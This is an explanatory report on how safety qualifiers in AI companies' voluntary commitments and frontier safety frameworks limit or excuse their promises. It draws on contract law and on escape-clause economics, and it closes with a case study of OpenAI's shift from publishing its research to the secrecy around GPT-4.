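# Safety qualifiers in AI companies' commitments and their use to justify reversals

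## What the clauses say and where they appear

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public commitments about how they will test their models, who can use them and when they would stop building them. A commitment is a public statement that the company will or will not do something, whether or not the law enforces it. Many commitments contain a safety qualifier, which is wording such as "if safe" or "as needed" that makes the promise depend on safety or on a judgement of what is appropriate. The wording matters because little else constrains frontier companies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls voluntary laboratory commitments the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable AI systems.

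In its 2018 Charter, for example, OpenAI committed to providing public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its research. It added that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing later. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. This was a reversal, meaning conduct or a new policy that departs from what an earlier commitment led readers to expect, even if the wording allowed the departure.

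Cases like this are hard to judge because outsiders often cannot tell why a company invoked its qualifier. The company may be doing what it said it would do, and for a good reason. For example, a laboratory that promised to publish its research should still withhold a recipe for a pathogen. But a company can cite the same qualifier when its real reason is commercial.

The clauses appear in several kinds of document. Founding charters state a company's purpose broadly, usually without a measurable condition. Release policies cover who gets access to a model, in what order, and whether the weights are open, meaning that anyone may download the model's parameters, run them and modify them. Governments also broker pledges in which many companies sign the same text. The White House obtained one in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments obtained another in 2024. In China, seventeen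 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The most detailed documents are frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on testing their most capable models for catastrophic risk and acting on the results. California and the EU have begun to attach legal duties to these frameworks.

### Frameworks, thresholds and if-then commitments

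*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) defines such frameworks by developers' advance commitments to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a specified threshold of dangerous capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted it that September.

In an "if-then commitment", a company first describes a way in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which this becomes a serious prospect and the framework requires stronger safeguards. The company tests its models against the threshold during training and before release. If a model reaches it, the company must apply the stated safeguards or stop. The finding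 that brings the condition into force is the trigger, and the person or body with authority to say whether it has occurred is the decider.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) excerpts as it stood in December 2025, has two such levels. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI also commits to safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

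"Sufficiently" leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever is deciding. Some companies have tried numerical thresholds instead. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. That is much easier to check for anyone with access to the test. A numerical threshold can still be lax, though. On MASK, a test of honesty, xAI required only a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 for deployment.

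### Four kinds of qualifier

It helps to sort qualifiers by what they permit a company to do.

Some clauses let companies withhold safety information. The signatories of the 2023 White House commitments promised to publish the results of their safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Withholding some details makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model helped to plan an attack could help someone plan one. But readers do not see what a company left out, so they cannot tell whether it withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

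Other clauses allow a company to proceed. Google DeepMind's framework, in the same METR collection, allows the company to treat the risk as acceptable even after a model has reached a dangerous threshold, if the model's weights have the recommended level of protection against theft, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". DeepMind suggests that security might be adequate if it matches what applies to other models of similar capability, or if the company judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. These exceptions may be sensible, since protecting a model does little good if an equally capable one is already unprotected. But they let a company miss its own recommended standard and proceed without breaking its commitment.

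Scope clauses limit what a promise covers. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company does not need to invoke an exception for a less powerful model.

Finally, a company can reserve the right to change its commitments. Magic, a small developer of coding models, tied its testing duties to a score on coding benchmarks and added that "we may update this threshold upward over time". Raising the threshold requires public evidence that models above the old one can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk, and approval by Magic's board with input from outside advisers. Other companies set less demanding terms. OpenAI, for example, simply describes its framework as a "living document" that it will update. A framework with no provision for change would probably be a bad one,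 since the science of testing these models is young. But all twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, including the nine with conditions for halting deployment and the eight with conditions for halting development, so companies can also change their commitments to halt.

The most common qualifier, "as appropriate", does not belong to any one kind because its effect depends on the verb it modifies. Microsoft lists phased release, starting with trusted users, as a step it takes "as appropriate" for models with novel capabilities, so it can also release such a model without phases. A company that promises to share information with governments "as appropriate" can withhold information.

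### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the first text in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its eight commitments cover topics such as red-teaming (paying people to attack a model to find its faults), the security of unreleased weights, watermarks for AI-generated media and public reports on what models can and cannot do.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) defines the frontier by example, naming GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Within days, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments did not apply to systems less capable than GPT-4 or equal to it, and seemingly not to narrow-purpose systems either (CNAS, 2023). The red-teaming commitment, for instance, covered "all major public releases of new models within scope",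 so it applied only to major public releases of new models that were ahead of the whole industry. The promises to do safety research and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change do not refer to particular models, so the scope clause does not limit them.

How much the clause excludes depends on whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release, which the drafters did not specify. If it means July 2023, almost every serious model of the past two years is in scope. If it means the day of release, only a model that takes the lead is in scope, so a company that always stays behind the leader never has to run the tests.

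Eight more companies signed in September, including Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI. Few of them were about to overtake GPT-4, so several of the promises would have required very little of them under the July wording. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for this second round, instead covers models more powerful than the most advanced one that the same company has produced, which is a stricter rule for companies behind the frontier. The September text also has qualifiers that the July text lacks. Companies are to test for the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and both red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law, regulation and "contractual obligations". The last condition is odd because companies negotiate their own contracts.

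*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to check whether the signatories kept their commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text, and applied them to the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers each scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator separately, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

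The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero by the paper's main account. The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 23%, because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in one of the charts. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but this overstates what the companies did, since half of them met the commitment automatically because they made no audio or image models.

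A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so these figures are not rates of broken promises. Except under the commitment on public reports, the companies had never promised to publish such evidence. Some had reason not to, since a full description of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them. Apple had less than six months between signing and the cut-off. The researchers were also generous in places. They gave Meta its point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

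A further limit is that Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model without first checking whether that model was powerful enough to fall within the scope clause. This was reasonable for a study of how companies behave, but a company whose flagship trailed GPT-4 could score zero on red-teaming without breaking any promise under the July wording. The study is therefore better evidence of how far practice fell short of what the public would have taken the commitments to mean than of broken promises.

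The two scorers worked from the same text and a detailed rubric, but they agreed on only 76% of the pairs when judging whether a company had shown that it did what it promised. The researchers name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement, along with uneven documentation.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second, more ambitious pledge. Sixteen companies signed, and the UK government emphasized that they came from China and the Middle East as well as the US. The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, which brought the number to twenty.

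*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, mixes qualified and unqualified commitments, sometimes within one sentence. Companies will assess a model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate, and define their thresholds for intolerable risk with input from trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. The text does not add this qualifier to the promise that a company will "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risks below its thresholds.

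This commitment is about as firm as voluntary ones get, but each company writes its own thresholds and assesses whether the remaining risk falls below them. The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", although they accepted a duty to explain any change and the reasons for it publicly. The drafters added that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, which rules out the vaguest wording if anyone holds the companies to it.

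Two other qualifiers from the White House text reappear in the Seoul text with changes. The scope is still frontier models, but it now also covers models that "match" the most advanced ones as well as those that "exceed" them. A company may also withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under the White House wording, the only test was whether disclosure was responsible. The Seoul wording puts safety and trade secrets in the same exception, and a company that uses it need not say which reason it is relying on.

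The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, METR's list included frameworks from twelve of the twenty: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR left IBM and Samsung off the list but noted that they had published similar documents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and finds that the frameworks differ substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability.

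Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Aviation had decades and many accidents from which to learn its standards, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Even so, a company that adopted the best practices already present among the twelve would score 54%. The researchers also found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as large as whether to pause development. In Seoul, the companies had not attached such language to their promise to stop.

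## When a conditional promise binds, and how to test its use

A promise to pause "as appropriate" can be binding even though the company that makes it also decides what is appropriate. Contracts often include conditions like this, and courts enforce them. Economists have studied a similar problem in monetary policy and trade, where governments promise to follow a rule but want a way out in an emergency. Contract law helps to tell a conditional promise from an empty one, and the economics helps to predict when a promisor will abuse the condition.

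### Illusory promises and satisfaction clauses

American lawyers call a promise illusory if its terms leave the promisor free to do as it likes. Such words are not a promise under section 77 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, and the commentary on that section.

A conditional promise is illusory only if the promisor controls the condition. Open Casebook, a free online collection of law textbooks, gives the example of an offer to sell a car if it rains tomorrow. That offer is valid because nobody controls the weather. An offer to sell the car if the seller mows the lawn tomorrow is probably illusory, because the seller can escape it by not mowing.

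A promise to release a model "if safe" depends on a condition the company only partly controls. The company cannot simply choose whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon. But it usually chooses whether to declare the model safe, and the release depends on that declaration.

Contracts often contain a condition of this in-between type, called a satisfaction clause, under which one party has to perform only if it is satisfied with something. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land next to his planned shopping center within 120 days, on the condition that a real estate firm obtained leases for the center that were "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out before the time was up, and the trial court sided with her, calling the agreement illusory. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that the developer's duty to judge the leases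 in good faith was enough to make his promise a real one.

The court relied on a rule that carries over well to AI companies. A party who invokes a satisfaction clause must be dissatisfied with the performance itself, not just with the contract, and "his dissatisfaction must be genuine". By this standard, a company that promised to publish a model's weights "if safe" can withhold them because it believes they are dangerous, but not because it regrets the promise.

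Sometimes the promisor must be reasonable as well as honest. Under section 228 of the Restatement, courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person in the promisor's position would be satisfied, if it is practicable to find out. *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc* (1983), a decision of the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court, concerned the aluminum walls of a Chevrolet plant in Indiana. General Motors had the final say on "artistic effect", and its representative rejected the walls because the finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. The subcontractor sued for the unpaid $23,000 and won. The court reasoned that a factory is not usually meant to be beautiful and that other knowledgeable people could judge whether the finish was good enough. Someone who commissions a portrait, by contrast, can reject it for any honest reason. The court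 added that General Motors could have had the same freedom if the parties had clearly intended it, so a promisor can obtain a more lenient standard by writing one into the contract.

Safety qualifiers probably involve both kinds of judgment. Whether a model can answer questions about growing a pathogen resembles the factory wall, since other experts can run the same test. The decision to release the model also depends on who might misuse it, how well the safeguards will hold and what other models can already do. That decision is closer to the shopping-center leases, which the California court thought involved too many factors for a reasonable-person standard. An outsider could fairly expect a company to be reasonable about the measurements and at least honest about the overall decision.

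Section 205 of the Restatement imposes a duty of good faith in every contract, but lawyers disagree about what it requires. Feinman's *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations* describes two main views. Robert Summers thought that good faith has no general meaning and serves to exclude various kinds of bad faith, and the Restatement adopted this approach. Steven Burton proposed a more specific view, that a party gives up certain opportunities by making a contract and acts in bad faith if it later tries to recapture them.

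Burton's version fits the AI cases particularly well. A company that promises to publish its research gives up the chance to profit by keeping it secret. If the company then cites safety to keep a profitable secret, it takes back what it gave up. It takes nothing back by withholding a result because it is dangerous, since readers of the original promise could expect that.

People can also sincerely believe what it suits them to believe. Newman (1997) quotes the Restatement's comment that a party can violate good faith "even though the actor believes his conduct to be justified". Some courts require more proof, such as evidence of a bad motive. Feinman criticizes the New Jersey Supreme Court for requiring this, which he thinks contradicts the definitions the court had just cited. The Restatement's view seems the better one to apply to AI companies, because executives who stand to gain from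 a finding of danger, or of safety, could easily persuade themselves of it.

However, most AI pledges are not contracts, so courts would generally not apply these rules to them. A contract normally requires consideration, meaning roughly that each side gives something in exchange. Open Casebook's *Enforceability* contrasts a promise to give someone a car, which is a gift, with a promise to give them the car for $10,000. A company that publishes a charter or a safety framework usually asks nothing of its readers in return, so its pledge is more like the gift. The law has exceptions to this requirement, and a statute can attach duties to a company's statements. In most cases, though, contract law can only supply a standard for what counts as keeping a conditional promise, and any consequences for falling short have to come from outside the courts.

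### Why an exit needs a price

Central banks face a similar problem. They want the public to believe they will keep inflation low, but no sensible bank would hold to a 2% target through a war or a bank run. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, recommend combining a simple rule that outsiders can verify with discretion to depart from it. The combination is attractive when rare shocks require a response before policymakers have learned enough to write a better rule. Developers of frontier models are arguably in this position, since they cannot list every dangerous ability a future model might have.

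But a government can use the same discretion to win an election. Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 how a political penalty can limit this abuse, and her *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) explains the idea in plain words. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts a political penalty. In normal times, dismissal is not worth the penalty, so the banker can ignore the government. In an extreme shock, dismissal would be worth the penalty. The banker knows this and gives way just far enough to keep the job, so the government gets the flexibility it needs without dismissing anyone.

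Trade agreements also have escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend its concessions without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that countries must face a penalty for using such a clause, "or else they will invoke it all the time". Under the postwar trade rules, for example, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. If the penalty is too high, countries under severe pressure will abandon the whole agreement instead.

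Suppose an AI company has promised to publish its models unless they are dangerous. Withholding any model gains the company 5, because rivals cannot copy it. Withholding a dangerous model gains it another 20, because it avoids lawsuits and lost customers. Invoking the safety clause may also harm the company, for example through public criticism or the resignation of researchers who joined in order to publish. The company withholds a model when the total gain exceeds this harm.

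| Cost of invoking the clause | Net gain from withholding a harmless model | Net gain from withholding a dangerous model | What the company withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | Every model |
| 15 | −10 | 10 | Only dangerous models |
| 30 | −25 | −5 | No models |

Any cost between 5 and 25 gives the result in the middle row. Below 5, the company withholds everything and can cite safety each time. Above 25, it publishes even dangerous models.

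This company knows which of its models are dangerous, but real companies often do not. If a company thinks a model has a probability *p* of being dangerous, it expects to gain 5 + 20*p* − *c* by withholding it, where *c* is the cost of invoking the clause. It withholds the model when *p* is greater than (*c* − 5)/20. That threshold is 5% when *c* is 6, 50% when *c* is 15, and 95% when *c* is 24. For harms as bad as the ones in frontier safety frameworks, a *c* near the bottom of the range is probably better, even though companies would then withhold more safe models.

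The 20 in the example counts only the harm to the company. If a dangerous release would do 2 in harm to the company and 2,000 to everyone else, the useful range shrinks to between 5 and 7. A cost of 15, which worked well before, would now lead the company to publish dangerous models. Public criticism of secrecy can therefore do damage if the company has little to lose from an accident.

When a clause lets a company go ahead, the company is tempted to release too much. One example is a competitor clause, which lets a company relax or limit its safeguards because of what rivals do. Releasing a model brings in revenue whether or not the exception is justified, so if using the exception has no downside for the company, it will do so whenever a release would make money.

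It also matters who bears the loss when an escape clause is used. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) shows that a loss to society as a whole will not by itself lead a policymaker to use the clause well. The policymaker has to face a penalty that the rest of society does not, and Obstfeld's examples include a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. Similarly, if a company withholds a model and the loss falls mainly on outside researchers who wanted to study it, the company has little added reason to use its safety qualifier well.

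Most of the penalty for departing from a voluntary pledge has to come from people who notice the departure and can act on it. Lohmann calls this an audience cost. The best audience can punish an unjustified departure and knows enough to forgive a justified one, but few audiences can do both. Voters can remove a government, but they may not understand its explanation when it has a good reason to break its word. Lohmann's example is a French government that had tied the franc to the German mark. German monetary policy no longer suited France after German reunification, so France might have had good reason to abandon the peg, but most voters would have seen only a humiliation. Specialists are more forgiving. Germany's central bank announced a money-supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it, but the bank explained each miss to the experts who followed its work, and its reputation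 did not suffer.

AI companies have similar audiences. Customers can hurt a company by leaving, but few can tell whether a biology evaluation justified withholding a model. The specialists who can tell are too few to affect its revenue much. The company's own researchers may come closest to the ideal audience, since they can see the evidence and are hard to replace while rivals are trying to hire them.

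Even a cost of the right size can fail to make a promise bind. In Obstfeld's model, workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages. This makes the fixed exchange rate more painful to maintain, so the government devalues in response to a smaller shock than it otherwise would. AI commitments could weaken in a somewhat similar way. If the public comes to expect companies to drop their promises, each new reversal will disappoint fewer people, and the audience cost will fall.

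Companies also tend to have more than one way out of a commitment. Rosendorff and Milner note that countries can often avoid using a trade agreement's escape clause by accusing foreign exporters of unfair pricing, which lets them protect an industry without paying compensation. Similarly, an AI company may be able to avoid criticism for invoking a safety exception by relying on a scope clause or amending its policy instead. A company that rarely invokes its safety qualifier has therefore not necessarily kept the promise attached to it.

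### What an invocation tells an outsider

*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) analyzes trade agreements in which each government has private information about the political pressure it faces. AI companies also have information that outsiders lack. How much a company's use of a safety qualifier should change outsiders' minds depends on whether the company invokes it when risk is high and not when it is low.

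Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous and that a company withholds 95 of them. If it also withholds half of the 900 harmless models, it withholds 545 in total, and the chance that a withheld model is dangerous is about 17%. If it withholds just 5% of the harmless models, the total falls to 140 and the chance rises to about 68%.

Both companies can truthfully say that they withhold nearly all dangerous models, and they catch them equally well. They differ only in how often they withhold harmless ones. If a company withheld every model, outsiders would learn nothing from its decision to withhold one, because the chance that the model was dangerous would stay at 10%.

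A company's decision to release a model is also evidence about whether the model is safe. The company that withholds half of its harmless models releases 455 models, of which 5, or about 1.1%, are dangerous. About 0.6% of the more selective company's releases are dangerous. Someone who only wants to know whether a released model is safe can therefore rely on the two companies about equally. The loose use of the clause mainly hurts people who want to know what a refusal to publish means and people who would have benefited from the withheld harmless models.

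These numbers do not show that the company with the 17% figure is dishonest. It may be unable to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, or it may think releasing a dangerous model is so much worse than withholding a harmless one that it should err heavily toward withholding. The share of withheld models that are dangerous also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1% of all models were dangerous, just 16% of the models withheld by even the selective company would be dangerous, so a single false alarm is weak evidence of bad faith.

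Evidence about the particular model can help more than a company's general record. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a system in which governments may set any tariff below an agreed cap but have to verify that circumstances justify going above it. Verification takes resources, so it makes sense to require it only for larger departures. An AI company could similarly keep discretion over small omissions, such as a few redacted test questions, but let outsiders check its reasons for withholding a whole model.

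### Five questions to ask of each case

A company may invoke a qualifier only a few times in a decade, which is too few for a statistical test, so any judgment has to rest largely on the details of each case. Five questions follow from the law and the economics.

1. Did the company state the trigger beforehand? If it did, outsiders can check whether the trigger occurred. If it described the danger only after deciding to withhold or release a model, it could have fitted the description to the decision.
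2. Who judged whether the trigger had occurred? A decider who shares in the profits has a reason to reach the profitable answer, even in good faith. An outside decider helps only if the company gives that person enough access and cannot easily ignore the result.
3. What evidence did the company publish? Test results and methods allow specialists to excuse a justified departure and to criticize an unjustified one. Where publication would be dangerous, a company can often show the evidence to a few outside experts instead.
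4. What did later events or outside tests show? This is the most direct evidence of whether the danger was real, although it often comes too late to affect the decision. A company can also be wrong about a danger after judging it reasonably.
5. Did invoking the clause cost the company or benefit it? A company that gives up revenue to withhold a model probably believes in the danger. In the worked example, a company that pays 15 to invoke the clause must think the model more likely than not to be dangerous.

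A benefit to the company does not prove that safety was a pretext. The company in the example earns 5 from withholding a model even when the model is dangerous. But an outsider can infer less from a decision that benefits the company, and so needs better answers to the other questions. Whether the company benefits may also depend on what it withholds. Refusing to sell a finished model gives up income, whereas keeping its training method secret costs little and hinders rivals.

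### Judging a precaution that worked

Later events are a poor guide to whether a precaution was justified if the precaution itself prevented the harm. If a company withholds a model and nothing bad happens, outsiders see the same outcome whether the model was harmless or the company was right that it was dangerous. That outcome should therefore hardly change the 17% or 68% they started with. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 raises this problem.

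When a company withholds a model and no harm follows, critics can cite the absence of harm as proof that the company exaggerated the danger, and the company can take credit for preventing a disaster that would never have happened. If a company releases a dangerous model, however, the release may produce visible evidence of the mistake. A simple count of bad outcomes therefore makes caution look worse than it is, because it includes needless precautions and omits the disasters that caution prevented.

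There are some ways around the problem. If another developer releases a similar model without restrictions, people use it widely, and the predicted harm does not appear, the original fear was probably too great, at least by the time of that release. The timing can matter a lot, because defenders may have used the delay to prepare. Outside experts can also test the withheld model without anyone releasing it. Their tests can show what the model can do, but are less informative about whether anyone would have used it to cause harm.

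Outsiders can also check what the company did with the time it gained. If it delayed a release so that others could fix security flaws, outsiders can ask how many flaws were fixed and how serious they were. If it delayed to study misuse, it should be able to produce a study. A company can make this check easier by saying at the start what it expects to find and which results would lead it to release the model. Without any of this information, outsiders can judge the decision by little more than what the company knew at the time and what it stood to gain.

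## OpenAI's promise of openness

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose name suggested that it would share its findings. It described its openness in several documents and attached different conditions in each, so whether its secrecy about GPT-4 in 2023 broke a promise depends on which document one judges it by.

### The founding documents

The earliest statement of the promise is in the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI filed in Delaware on December 8, 2015, and later attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity regulator. Under the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing software means publishing its code for anyone to use and modify.

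This promise is weak because OpenAI only had to try, and the certificate does not define when open-sourcing is applicable. Danger would presumably be a reason not to open-source, but expense or a rival's interest in the code might be too. The board had the power to decide. Under the bylaws, its directors were the corporation's only members, so they also elected the next board. In 2017 the directors included Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who later faced each other in court over what OpenAI had promised.

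Three days after the filing, OpenAI (2015) announced publicly that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. It attached no safety condition to either statement, but it did attach one to a broader hope in the same post, that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the post that day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The same words appear in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day.

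On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible", without the word "safely". The page still has its original date and no note of an edit. If the missing word matters, this is a silent revision, meaning a material change to a commitment that the company does not identify in its own account of the revision. The edit seems more likely to have been careless than planned, because it works against OpenAI. Without "safely", the founding promise looks more generous than it was, and the later secrecy looks worse.

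OpenAI made a firmer commitment when it applied for tax-exempt status in September 2016, which it received that November. Beaty (2024), a reporter for the Associated Press, quotes the application, in which OpenAI wrote that it "will regularly release its research results on its website" and share its software under open source licenses. OpenAI also intended to keep ownership of its intellectual property, which is compatible with open source licensing because the owner of a program can license it to everyone. Of the early statements, this one probably gave outsiders the most reason to rely on it, because OpenAI wrote "will" in an application for a valuable government benefit.

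Other statements from the period are closer to hopes than promises. In June 2016, OpenAI (2016) wrote that it wanted "to share our plans and capabilities along the way", and the 2017 registration form repeats the phrase with "openly" added.

On an early mission page, published when it had a staff of 60, OpenAI said it presented work at the leading machine-learning conferences and open-sourced its tools. It promised that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but expected eventually to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. This wording allows secrecy for safety but not for profit.

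### What the founders told each other

The founders had already discussed a narrower meaning of "open" in private. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI released the exchange in March 2024, days after Musk first sued, in a post titled *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, so the company chose which emails to publish.

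Sutskever was responding to an article about a scenario in which AI improves very suddenly and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI published everything in that situation, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use its work to build the unsafe system first. OpenAI's leaders were making this safety argument for secrecy to each other in private in January 2016, long before GPT-4 and when the company had no product to protect.

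Sutskever also wrote in the email that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2016 because it published its work could not have known that its leaders expected to stop, and neither could the tax officials who read, eight months after the email, that OpenAI would regularly release its results. The public can only base its expectations on what a company tells it, so the email is good evidence that the safety concern was sincere but poor evidence that the public promise was conditional.

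### The Charter's forecast

OpenAI gave the public some of this warning in its 2018 Charter. It committed to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It wrote that "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research", but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

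The Charter commits OpenAI to providing public goods and mentions publishing only as an example of what OpenAI was providing in 2018. Read literally, the Charter would let OpenAI stop publishing altogether, as long as it provided some other public good. But OpenAI also explained why it expected to publish less, and competition was not among the reasons. A reader in 2018 could fairly have expected that when OpenAI withheld research, it would do so because the research was dangerous.

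OpenAI also anticipated commercial pressure when it wrote the Charter. It expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" that could compromise broad benefit.

The publishing clause does not specify who decides when it applies, and it has no trigger that an outsider could check. OpenAI was more specific about the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI, for which it gave an example trigger with a probability and a time limit.

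### GPT-4

In 2020, OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, the mix of its training data and the computing power used to train it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld these details for GPT-4, along with its architecture, hardware and training method. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not explain how knowing the number of parameters would help anyone do harm.

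The GPT-4 Technical Report contains a good deal about the model's dangers. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before the release and had hired more than fifty outside experts to look for problems. A long appendix describes what they found, with examples of harmful answers from early versions of the model. This fits the Charter's forecast fairly well, since OpenAI published less about how to build the model and more about its risks. The company also planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It did not name them, so readers could not check whether any such advice had influenced the decision.

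The day after the release, Sutskever compared the two reasons in an interview with James Vincent of The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* (2023). He said that GPT-4 had been hard to build and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source AI if it was going to become extremely powerful.

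This is a little hard to reconcile with his 2016 email, which described early openness as the right strategy and later secrecy as the natural next step. Perhaps he came to think that OpenAI should have become secretive earlier. Either way, OpenAI's chief scientist said publicly that the bigger reason for the secrecy around GPT-4 was competition, a reason the Charter had not mentioned.

Secrecy can also reduce safety. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, told Vincent that people need to know what went into a model to judge where it will fail. Without the training data, for instance, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model solved a test problem or was trained on the answer. OpenAI cited the safety implications of disclosure without saying how it had weighed them against the safety benefits, and it offered to discuss that balance only with advisers it chose.

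### Access in place of publication

OpenAI's more recent statements describe openness mainly as access to its products. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published under the chief executive's name and dated April 26, 2026, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. OpenAI aims to make "truly general AI" available to as many people as it can. None of the five principles concerns publishing research, and the only mention of open source is a plan to use AI models to help secure other people's open-source software. This is close to what Sutskever told his colleagues ten years earlier, that the public should have the benefits of AI but need not have the science.

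Altman also promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The Decoder, a German AI news site, notes that the adaptability principle explicitly reserves the right to change course. Reserving that right is reasonable if the company explains its changes, but Altman does not mention the Charter or its publishing clause.

It is unclear whether *Our principles* replaced the Charter. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, treats the new text as a revision of the company's earlier priorities. The Charter remains on OpenAI's website, however. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The memorandum commits the PBC to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute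 the Mission". If the Charter still applies, so does its forecast that safety and security will be the reasons for publishing less. If *Our principles* replaced it, OpenAI made the change without announcing it, six months after signing the memorandum, even though the new document promises transparency about such changes.

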